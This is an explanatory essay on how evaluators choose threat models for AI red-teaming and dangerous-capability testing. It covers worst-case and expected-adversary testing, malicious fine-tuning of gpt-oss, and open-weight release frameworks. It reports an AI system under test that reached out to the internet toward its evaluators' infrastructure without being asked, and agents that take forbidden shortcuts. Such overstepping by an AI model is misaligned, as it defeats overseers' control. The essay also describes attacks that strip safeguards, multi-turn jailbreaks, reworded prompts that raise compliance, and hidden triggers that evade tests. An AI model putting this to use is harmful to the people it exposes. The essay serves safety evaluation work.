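# Choosing threat models for red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation under uncertainty

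## What a threat model assumes and why it often cannot be calibrated

Developers of advanced AI systems, and the government institutes that check their work, test a new system for danger before deciding what to do with it. In red-teaming, a group of people or a program plays the adversary and tries to make the system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the system can do, or help someone do, something severely harmful, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. In safeguard testing, testers attack the protections around the system (its training to refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, a monitor on its users) to see whether they hold. These methods overlap but can need opposite set-ups. Capability testers prefer a version that never refuses, because a refusal hides what the system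 could have done, while safeguard testers leave every refusal and filter switched on.

Developers use the results to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or withhold it. Many large developers have published safety frameworks that set in advance what precautions a given capability would call for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these as if-then commitments. Past a lower threshold, a company may limit the system to users whose identity it has verified. Past a higher one, it may keep the system from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over fears about cyberattacks. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead a developer to release a dangerous system. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test that is too strict holds back a useful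 system and may leave people distrusting the tests when a real danger appears. If the developer publishes the system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer cannot reverse the decision.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks a dangerous-capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators list the routes by which the system could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful acts, and then try to get the system to perform them. If the system succeeds, the developer takes some precaution, such as delaying release until it has dealt with the risk. If the system fails, the developer infers that it is probably safe to deploy, but this inference can be no more reliable than the initial list of routes.

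### The parts of a threat model

The list comes from a threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about who or what may cause harm, and with what goal, knowledge, access, skill and resources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, but if it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the door, it gives them personnel files. A team equipped for burglary will learn little about whether the staff can be fooled.

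For an AI system the main parts are these:

- the goal, for instance stealing data, disabling a service or killing many people;
- knowledge of the system, from seeing only what goes in and comes out to holding the full weights;
- access, which may be a public chat window, a commercial programming interface, the downloaded weights, or a position further upstream, such as supplying a tool that the system uses;
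- skill, both in the harmful field and in handling AI;
- budget, meaning money, computing power, equipment, helpers and time;
- the number of attempts, from a single query to a campaign over many sessions.

Writers divide these up differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses four dimensions (position, knowledge, goal and persistence), while Zhang uses six that concern only what the attacker brings, including organisational capacity and time horizon. A threat model also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how an attacker with these characteristics will act, such as whether they give up after a refusal or rephrase the request and try again.

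Some published threat models specify most of the parts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, assumes a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who can query a commercial system repeatedly and has no laboratory. The developer Magic, in a passage quoted by Zhang, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies describe the attacker only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Of the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhang surveyed in April 2026, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

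These gaps matter because a change in one part can reverse a result. Suppose a system succeeds at some harmful task in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. An attacker who makes five attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With a hundred attempts the figure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. Whether to score a system on five attempts or on a hundred is one of the questions that Zhang finds open in many of the policies. (Independence is the generous assumption here. A system that lacks one necessary skill will fail the hundredth time for the same reason as the first.)

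A single assumption can also change which tests are worth running. Gekker and colleagues describe a decision maker who worries that software developers without security training might use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Once the decision maker assumes that the attackers are employees, the AI system's ability to scout a target from outside no longer needs to be measured, because an employee already knows the target. The decision maker instead needs to measure the system's ability to move from machine to machine inside the network.

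Readers can therefore learn little from an attack success rate alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing these rates across threat models. An assumption can also be common without being realistic. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 51.9% of the 77 papers that stated the attacker's access assumed an attacker who can only send queries. The survey attributes this partly to such attacks being easy to study.

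### People who misuse a system, and systems that act harmfully

In all these cases a person intends the harm and the system helps, whereas in the other family of threat models the system itself takes the harmful action. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks, the threat actor is an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. Under time pressure or short of resources, the agent may take a forbidden shortcut to an otherwise legitimate goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions.

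The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a real instance in July 2026. It had misconfigured a test of hacking ability, making it impossible to solve. The system under test wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet, trying to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The system did no damage and leaked nothing. No attacker had asked it to do any of this. One case shows that such conduct occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

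That frequency is the system's propensity, meaning how often it does something harmful in given circumstances, as distinct from its capability, meaning whether it can. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) treats the two as separate things to evaluate. For misuse, capability and uplift matter most because a person supplies the intent. Uplift is how much the system improves that person's chance of success over what they could manage without it. For a system that acts by itself, a tester needs to know both its capability and its propensity.

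The two families also set different standards for the testers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that for misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what the system can do. They may well be better than amateurs, particularly if they have a version without refusal training and the public has only a monitored interface, but they may not be better than a state. For a system acting by itself, the evaluators would have to come close to finding the system's true limit, because it might use its abilities better than they could.

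### Calibration, and why it fails here

An insurer can solve a similar problem with young drivers through calibration, which means adjusting a behaviour model until its predictions match observed frequencies. Suppose it covers 10,000 young drivers and predicts that 5% will crash in a year. If 700 do, it raises its prediction to 7% and checks the new figure against the next year's count. This works because crashes are common and next year's roads and drivers resemble this year's.

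Severe attacks with AI are far less common. If they occurred independently at a steady rate of one per century, about 90% of decades would pass without one. At three per century, about 74% would. A decade without an attack is therefore only weak evidence for one rate over the other, although the difference matters when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

Developers do not have years of data on a system they are about to release. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve markedly from month to month while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart considered whether forecasters could earn trust through a run of accurate predictions. They found no such track record in 2024 and thought there might be too few generations of systems before a dangerous one to build it. Cybersecurity does have catalogues of attackers' methods,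 such as MITRE ATT&CK, but analysts compiled them from past incidents, and Zhang objects that a release decision concerns people who have not acted yet. The release may even create some of these attackers by letting novices do what used to require an expert.

Testers can make their own observations, but they observe proxy tasks rather than real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry association, describes several designs. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test for the one skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices work through a harmless imitation of a long stretch of the attack, some with the AI system and some without. The bottleneck design assumes that the experts are right about what holds attackers back, so it fails if attackers have a way around the bottleneck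 that the experts did not think of.

Even a simple proxy can go wrong in several ways. Gekker and colleagues imagine a test in which the system must find a flaw in a piece of code. If the flaw appeared in the system's training data, the system may remember the answer. Otherwise, it may look the answer up if it can search the internet. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less like a real attack, since attackers are online.

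Both attackers and AI systems may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Hired red-teamers don't represent criminals well, and Bengio and colleagues report that results vary with who is on the team, their instructions, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the system can access. They also report that systems increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

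### Why a test score is a lower bound

A low score may reflect weak elicitation, the effort testers put into prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a system can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart) gives an example from the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, on which the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. When Project Naptime gave the same model better software and tools, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The 5% figure was correct, but only for the original set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which elicitation affected results on some tasks more than the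 model version did.

The logic is easy to write down. Let s(m) be the system's success rate at a task when someone uses method m, where a method includes the prompt, the tools, any extra training and the computing budget. The system's capability at that task is the highest s(m) over M, the set of all methods anyone could use. Testers try some smaller set T and report the best result they find. Since T lies inside M,

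max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M.

A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may mean only that the evaluators did not try a method that would have worked. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a proof that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out without the system's cooperation.

The most a particular attacker can achieve is the highest s(m) over A, the methods available to that attacker. If T, the methods tested, includes all of A, the best test result is an upper limit for that attacker, though a stronger one might exceed it. But testing the system can't establish that T covers A, because that is a claim about the attacker and has to come from the threat model. Microsoft agrees in its framework that elicitation should match the resources of the actors it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that passage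 75% and asked what those resources were.

Some scores are much looser lower bounds than others. AISI measures how capability changes with computing budget, and treats the score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when AISI tested it on simulated networks in April 2026 with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a system processes). The system also failed on a network that imitated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every system levelled off within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A flat curve is decent evidence that more of the same computing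 would not help, though a better tool still might.

A lower bound applies to the task in the test and does not imply that the truth is much worse. Bengio and colleagues note that systems can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, so the score overstates their real ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists. Uncertainty can still be a reason to act. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) is otherwise critical of access limits but concedes that they are a rational hedge for a provider that cannot bound what others will elicit.

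### Four ways of choosing

Because the data do not determine the threat model, evaluators have to choose one. One approach is to assume the strongest adversary, since protections that hold against the best attacker should hold against the rest. Another is to assume the adversaries one expects, and to match the tests and precautions to them. A third is to weight several threat models by probability and choose the action with the best average result. A fourth, the bounded worst case, is to assume the most harmful behaviour within a stated set of actors, resources or conditions. Developers often mix these approaches in their wording. According to Zhang's survey, OpenAI aims at "the high end of expected elicitation", which is partly a forecast and partly a safety margin.

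Much of the disagreement is about whether "the worst imaginable model" identifies a specific threat model when there is no stated limit on what counts, since someone can usually imagine a worse one. People who accept some limit still disagree about whether uncertainty justifies deliberately overestimating the harm a release would do. They also disagree about how far trials and incident records can replace assumptions. A developer who expects a lot from such evidence has less need for a pessimistic rule.

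## The case for testing against the strongest adversary

Testers who can't find out who will attack an AI system can still ask what would happen if the most capable attacker did. They then need to describe only that attacker, whereas calibration would require a record of many attackers.

### The dominance argument

Let B be a set of behaviour models. Let L(a, b) be the loss if the developer takes action a and b turns out to be true, and let t be the largest loss the developer will accept. For a given action a, write b* for the member of B that makes the loss greatest. If L(a, b*) ≤ t, then for every b in B

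L(a, b) ≤ L(a, b*) ≤ t.

If an action is acceptable against the worst adversary under consideration, it is acceptable against all the others. The developer therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely each adversary is.

The losses in this example are invented and count both the harm from misuse and the benefits users miss out on. The developer will accept a loss of up to 10.

| Action | Novice | Skilled team | State-backed group |
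|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 3 | 14 | 40 |
| Offer a monitored interface | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Withhold the system | 6 | 6 | 6 |

We can use this argument to show that an action is acceptable, but not that it is a mistake. The monitored interface passes against the state-backed group, so it passes against everyone. Publishing the weights fails against that group, but it would still be the better choice if only novices ever attacked, with a loss of 3 compared with 6 for withholding them.

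It also needs B to include the real attacker. If the developer left that attacker out, passing the test doesn't limit the loss they could cause. The developer can guard against this by adding more attackers to B, but each addition can raise but never lower the worst-case loss, which can make it harder to find an action that passes. There may be no acceptable action. With a tolerance of 5 instead of 10, every row of the table fails, including withholding, and the developer needs another rule for choosing among unacceptable options.

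The strongest attacker is the worst member of B only if they can do everything the weaker ones can, and a well-funded hacking group may still lack an employee's password. Strength is an even less reliable guide when the developer counts only the harm that the release adds, because a state laboratory that can already make a pathogen gains little from an AI system, while a novice might gain a lot. The most worrying attacker for uplift may therefore be someone with little skill in biology who has obtained a system modified by someone skilled in AI.

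### Kerckhoffs, the eavesdropper and other reasons for pessimism

Security engineers have long reasoned this way. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus, as long as the key stays secret. An army can replace a stolen key much more easily than it can replace its cipher. A developer who publishes an AI system's weights is in a worse position than Kerckhoffs's army, because the attacker has the whole apparatus and there is no key to keep secret.

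Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret, came from a similar assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagines someone objecting that this assumption is unrealistically pessimistic. The cryptographer can agree that nobody is spying on most messages and still continue the research, because it will either produce a method that also works in every easier case or show that people need another way to keep eavesdroppers out.

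This applies the dominance argument, which works well in cryptography partly because unnecessary caution there does little harm. Encryption barely inconveniences users when nobody is listening, whereas withholding an AI system deprives would-be users of its benefits every day.

Shlegeris wrote the essay, in December 2021, because he thought people were running together several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. The wish for a general solution, as in cryptography, is one of six:

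- **Someone is optimising against you.** An adversary searches for the action that your precautions miss, so rare failures matter.
- **Most of the possibilities are bad.** Nobody is looking for a bad outcome, but a process that picks more or less blindly will probably land on one.
- **You want a solution that works in general.** You avoid assumptions that might not hold.
- **Your work matters most in worse worlds than you expect.** If success follows an S-shaped curve, extra progress helps most where the odds are even. (On the logistic curve that Shlegeris uses, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times larger at p = 50% than at 1% or 99%.) Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect.
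- **Many unlikely things all have to go right.** Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to infiltrate the team that labels training data, but he thinks there are perhaps a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 39%.
- **People are too optimistic about their plans.** Shlegeris credits this one to Ryan Greenblatt.

One reader said the essay cleared up a confusion, while another complained that it reads like a list with no clear thread. But the difference between the first two reasons is important, and Shlegeris admits he had just caught himself mixing them up.

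Suppose that one possible action in a million would be disastrous. A process that picks an action at random has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but an adversary who can search the whole list is almost certain to cause one. Similarly, a filter that catches 99 of every 100 phrasings of a harmful request prevents about 99% of the harm from people who stumble on a phrasing at random, but it may delay a determined attacker by only an afternoon.

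So the two reasons call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If an adversary is optimising against us, the reply is that the harmful action is strange, but the adversary will pick it because it is harmful. The objector then has to show that nobody is searching for such an action, that none exists, or that it is too hard to find. If most of the possibilities are bad, the reply is that the scenario isn't far-fetched, and the two sides should argue about what proportion are bad. Shlegeris gives the example of training an AI system. If half of the systems that training could produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50%, because training doesn't select for dangerous ones.

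The cryptographer's reply differs from the others because it concedes that the scenario is unlikely. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris quotes, distinguishes reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do. A developer may test against a state-backed attacker for either kind of reason. Evidence that states aren't interested in the system would undermine the first kind but not the second.

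### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Before the release, they trained the larger model further to try to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

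The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for this kind of training, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who can't train a system as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own most effective methods.

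Wallace and colleagues call their aim "worst-case" and their adversary "realistic", and the study is partly both. It assumes an attacker with OpenAI's in-house methods, which few real attackers have, but a truly worst-case attacker would spend more than seven figures.

The limit on training from scratch is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming a reasonable rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $4.2 million, which is also seven figures. The main obstacles for this attacker are therefore a lack of expertise and data, and the cost of failed runs before a successful one.

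The results compare the retrained system with o3, a stronger OpenAI system whose weights are not public. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. Retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On a separate set of tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

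On hacking tasks, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training hardly helped. On simulated networks, all the systems scored 0% without hints. Most of the failures happened because the system managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. They had little to do with security knowledge.

The researchers also asked how far an attacker could get simply by retrying. They fitted the formula

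chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts failing for the same reason. With α = 1 the attempts are independent. With α = 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones, so a system with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once with probability 18%, not 87%. From the fitted curve they estimated that retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to afford that many. Someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

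OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

Wallace and colleagues also asked what releasing gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available. They compared a retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained model was generally the most capable of the four in biology, though often by little, and on most tests one of the others came close to the released version of gpt-oss. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the other three models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst case.

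This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, so it doesn't threaten the conclusion that the release added little. But it also means nobody learned how dangerous the existing systems could become if the same team worked on them. The comparison also leaves out how easy each model is to run and fine-tune, which the researchers acknowledge. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and that convenience matters most to attackers with few resources. We can't learn much about those attackers from a test with a seven-figure budget.

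The premises of the dominance argument are open to question here too. METR (2025) reviewed the method before release, under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the system extensively for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. Such a company intends no harm and falls outside the threat model, but it could increase the system's dangerous capabilities more than the attacker in the threat model could.

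METR was also dissatisfied with OpenAI's account of what counts as acceptable. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology but did not share them, so an outsider can see the scores but can't check them against the thresholds.

The training may also have missed something. Wallace and colleagues say that their data sets were fairly small and their software tools basic, and that training on more biology texts might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. They have some evidence against the last possibility. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology data in several of the sources used to train gpt-oss, yet the system did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI system trained without that cut.

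### Guidance for open-weight releases in late 2026

Such testing remains rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of no other frontier open-weight system whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They think assessing the real risks requires testing under tampering, meaning any deliberate modification of the released system, but say nobody has settled which modifications a worst-case estimate should include. Most research covers fine-tuning, but an attacker can also delete parts of a system, merge it with another or train a new system on its answers.

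*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recommendation, which is that developers should assess an open-weight system by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. The framework calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step. It also sets a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than it would for a system behind an interface, because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw the system after release.

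The framework's reason for concentrating on the well-resourced actor partly addresses the weakness in the word "strongest". It describes four interacting tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A professional team can remove a system's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then download. Testing against the professional team therefore also gives the developer some information about the risk from ordinary users.

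The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. This condition applies the dominance argument to release decisions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more broadly, and finally as full published weights.

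Tse and colleagues add a comparison with what is already available. They warn, as Wallace and colleagues did, that releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. But unless the testers have tried everything the attacker could, simulated tampering only gives a higher lower bound on what attackers could extract, so Tse and colleagues are too generous when they describe it as giving a tighter upper bound.

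Organisations that adopt open weights face a different attacker. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that someone may have altered the model file before it arrived. The companies advise checking a cryptographic signature before testing behaviour, because tests can't establish that the file is the one the developer published. An attacker who has hidden a trigger in the model can make it behave well under every test that lacks the trigger.

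### When every safeguard fails

The main objection to testing against the strongest adversary is that a strong enough adversary makes every safeguard look useless. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls safeguards on open-weight systems "effectively meaningless". Casper and colleagues agree that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any system's safeguards. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who controls the training data, the objective and the number of training steps, and argues that the defences erode as training continues. If every safeguard fails the test, evaluators can't tell good ones from bad ones, and developers have little reason to build better ones.

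One answer is to measure how much an attacker must spend to succeed. An adversary with unlimited resources can remove a safeguard whether doing so costs $20 or $2 million, but the more expensive one stops far more people. Casper and colleagues accept that a practical defence can only make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. So far the burden is small. They read independent tests as showing that the best safeguards added after the main training last several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though suitable training data may be harder to find.

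Attackers also have a natural ceiling. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a way of protecting part of a released system, points out that someone with far greater resources could train or heavily repurpose a separate harmful system. Protecting the released one matters less against such a person, since they don't need it. The strongest adversary worth testing against is therefore roughly the strongest one for whom the release makes a difference. That is a principled reason for OpenAI to exclude attackers who could build their own gpt-oss, even if the $4.2 million estimate suggests that the line is hard to draw. (Others would have a rule set the limit.)

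The gpt-oss study also shows that a system can pass without any working safeguard. Wallace and colleagues removed the system's refusals and trained it for harm, but it still performed below o3 because it lacked the underlying ability. A developer can try to keep a system from gaining that ability by filtering dangerous material out of the original training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, although an attacker can still give the system a textbook. Casper and colleagues report mixed evidence for filtering, which greatly reduced dangerous biological knowledge in some studies but had a weak effect in gpt-oss.

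As systems improve, they are less likely to pass the test because they lack dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight systems might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. If a developer's system reached that level and an attacker could remove its safeguards in minutes, it would fail the test every time, and the developer would have to restrict or withhold it.

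Guardrails can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems, Hugging Face's investigators found that the guardrails on advanced closed systems blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected attack. According to CBS News, they used open-weight systems instead.

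## The case for testing against the adversaries one expects

Red teams have limited time, and testing attacks that nobody will attempt leaves less of it for attacks that happen every day. People who favour realistic tests therefore want testers to copy the budget, access and motives of the attackers a system will probably face. They also doubt that a test against the strongest adversary covers everyone else in practice. That adversary may be able to do everything the weaker ones can, but the testers playing the part only have time to try some of it. If they spend that time on methods that need a research laboratory, they may never notice that a user can get past the system's refusals by asking politely several times.

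### Attackers have budgets too

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that defending against every possible attack suits high-assurance settings but is the wrong standard for crime aimed at two billion internet users. Criminals who want money have limited gains and real costs, so their attacks must be profitable on average and work on a large population.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that anyone can access if they know the name of the customer's dog. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding out a dog's name costs $2, that the name gives access to one account in a thousand, and that each of those accounts yields $100. A criminal who tries this on a million people spends $2 million and steals $100,000. A red team could show that the attack works, but nobody who wanted to make money would run it at scale.

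This reasoning doesn't extend to a state, or to a group that wants to kill people, because neither has to break even.

Another reason to prefer a specific attacker is that testing can be more thorough. Testers can't try every method that anyone could use, but they might come close to trying every method available to someone with a chat window, no programming skills and one afternoon to spend. The score would then be close to an upper limit on what that person could achieve.

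### Scale AI's roadmap

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that red-teams AI systems for their developers, describes what a realistic attacker would look like. It argues that the many conference papers on red-teaming don't, taken together, study the right problems. It recommends that testers state the attackers' goals, access and resources, how many attackers there are, and whether the attacker is the user or someone who can plant text where the system will read it.

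For a closed system, which users reach only through the developer's interface, the roadmap assumes a limited number of queries, because the developer can ban users and fix flaws. The limit matters most for attacks that rarely work. If an attack succeeds once in 200 independent attempts on average, banning the attacker after 20 attempts instead of 1,000 cuts their chance of succeeding at least once from 99% to about 10%. A banned user may come back under another name, so Wang and colleagues also call for better ways to detect duplicate accounts.

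Evaluators who test against the adversaries they expect assume that an attacker with open weights can fine-tune the system. An attacker who can remove the safeguards that way has little reason to search for an ingenious prompt. A study that gives the attacker the weights but forbids fine-tuning therefore tests against too weak an attacker, so making a threat model more realistic can mean strengthening the attacker as well as weakening it.

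Wang and colleagues also rank multi-turn conversations above single messages. Systems trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to longer conversations, filters catch single messages more easily, and developers can quickly patch the harder single-message attacks. These are good reasons to think that long conversations are dangerous and that an attacker could plausibly use them, but the roadmap doesn't show how often attackers do.

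### Adversary emulation

Cybersecurity teams look for that evidence in records of past attacks and use it for adversary emulation. A red team picks a particular hacking group or type of attacker, collects what investigators know about its goals, resources and habits, and attacks the client as that attacker would. The team and the client first agree on rules of engagement that set the scope of the exercise and the choice of attacker.

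Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should test against the adversaries they expect. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities, which are routine stages of a cyber exercise, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves the AI. If a company's AI assistant can read its customer records, stealing an administrator's password may be easier than tricking the assistant.

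Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to build profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and system logs, update them often, and start with the weaknesses that are both serious and likely to attract an attack. Some people object that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that a structure borrowed from software security would hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. That is a good answer for hacking, but it doesn't help much with biological weapons, where there is no comparable record of attackers to copy.

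Enough cyberattacks have been recorded to base a test on them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They used these and other incident records to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, based on how common each was, how much harm it could do and how much AI was likely to help. They then used breach investigations and experts' cost estimates to identify the stages attackers find hardest, and chose 50 challenges that test those stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the challenges, including one of the 12 hardest.

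Evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, but Rodriguez and colleagues saw significant potential for AI in less studied stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and avoiding detection. One of their main sources was known hacking groups' use of Google's own Gemini. That evidence leaves out attackers whom Google didn't recognise and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

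### From capability to likely harm

Two researchers at Cisco, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score says little about risk until someone asks who would use the capability and what would follow. How often attackers use it depends partly on how reliably it works, which benchmarks can estimate. It also depends on four things that benchmarks usually leave out:

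- whether it makes existing attacks cheaper;
- whether it lets attackers reach many more victims at once;
- whether people with little skill can use it;
- whether it helps attackers get past existing defences.

A capability's impact depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

AI-written phishing emails seem to do well on all four frequency factors. Yet the FBI's complaint centre found no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it put down to the closure of a free domain-name service. Criminals may therefore have been short of web addresses, not well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Herley's suggestion that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only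 the most gullible people reply. If so, a test that rewards convincing emails measures the wrong skill. (They allow that attackers may simply be adopting the technology slowly.)

Their own experiment concerns a more ordinary kind of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for help with small technical tasks. They wrote 100 prompts based on techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and worded them as an attacker might. In one, the attacker asks how to search part of a Linux computer's file system for API keys, which programs use much as people use passwords. For each prompt they also wrote a short version that revealed the malicious intent. They ran every test five times on three leading systems of 2024.

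| System | Complied when the intent was plain | Complied with the neutral prompt | Answered the neutral prompt correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The same systems complied only 8% to 34% of the time on 40 blunter requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark. A developer who tested refusals with those requests would have greatly overestimated how often the system refuses attackers. But part of the gap is unavoidable, because many of the neutral prompts are questions an honest administrator might ask, and a system that refused them would be less useful.

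Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that this kind of help posed only a moderate risk. It sped up known techniques, but it didn't let attackers work on a much larger scale or a complete novice carry out a whole attack. They reached this conclusion by judgement rather than calculation, so someone who thought novices gained more could use the same factors and disagree.

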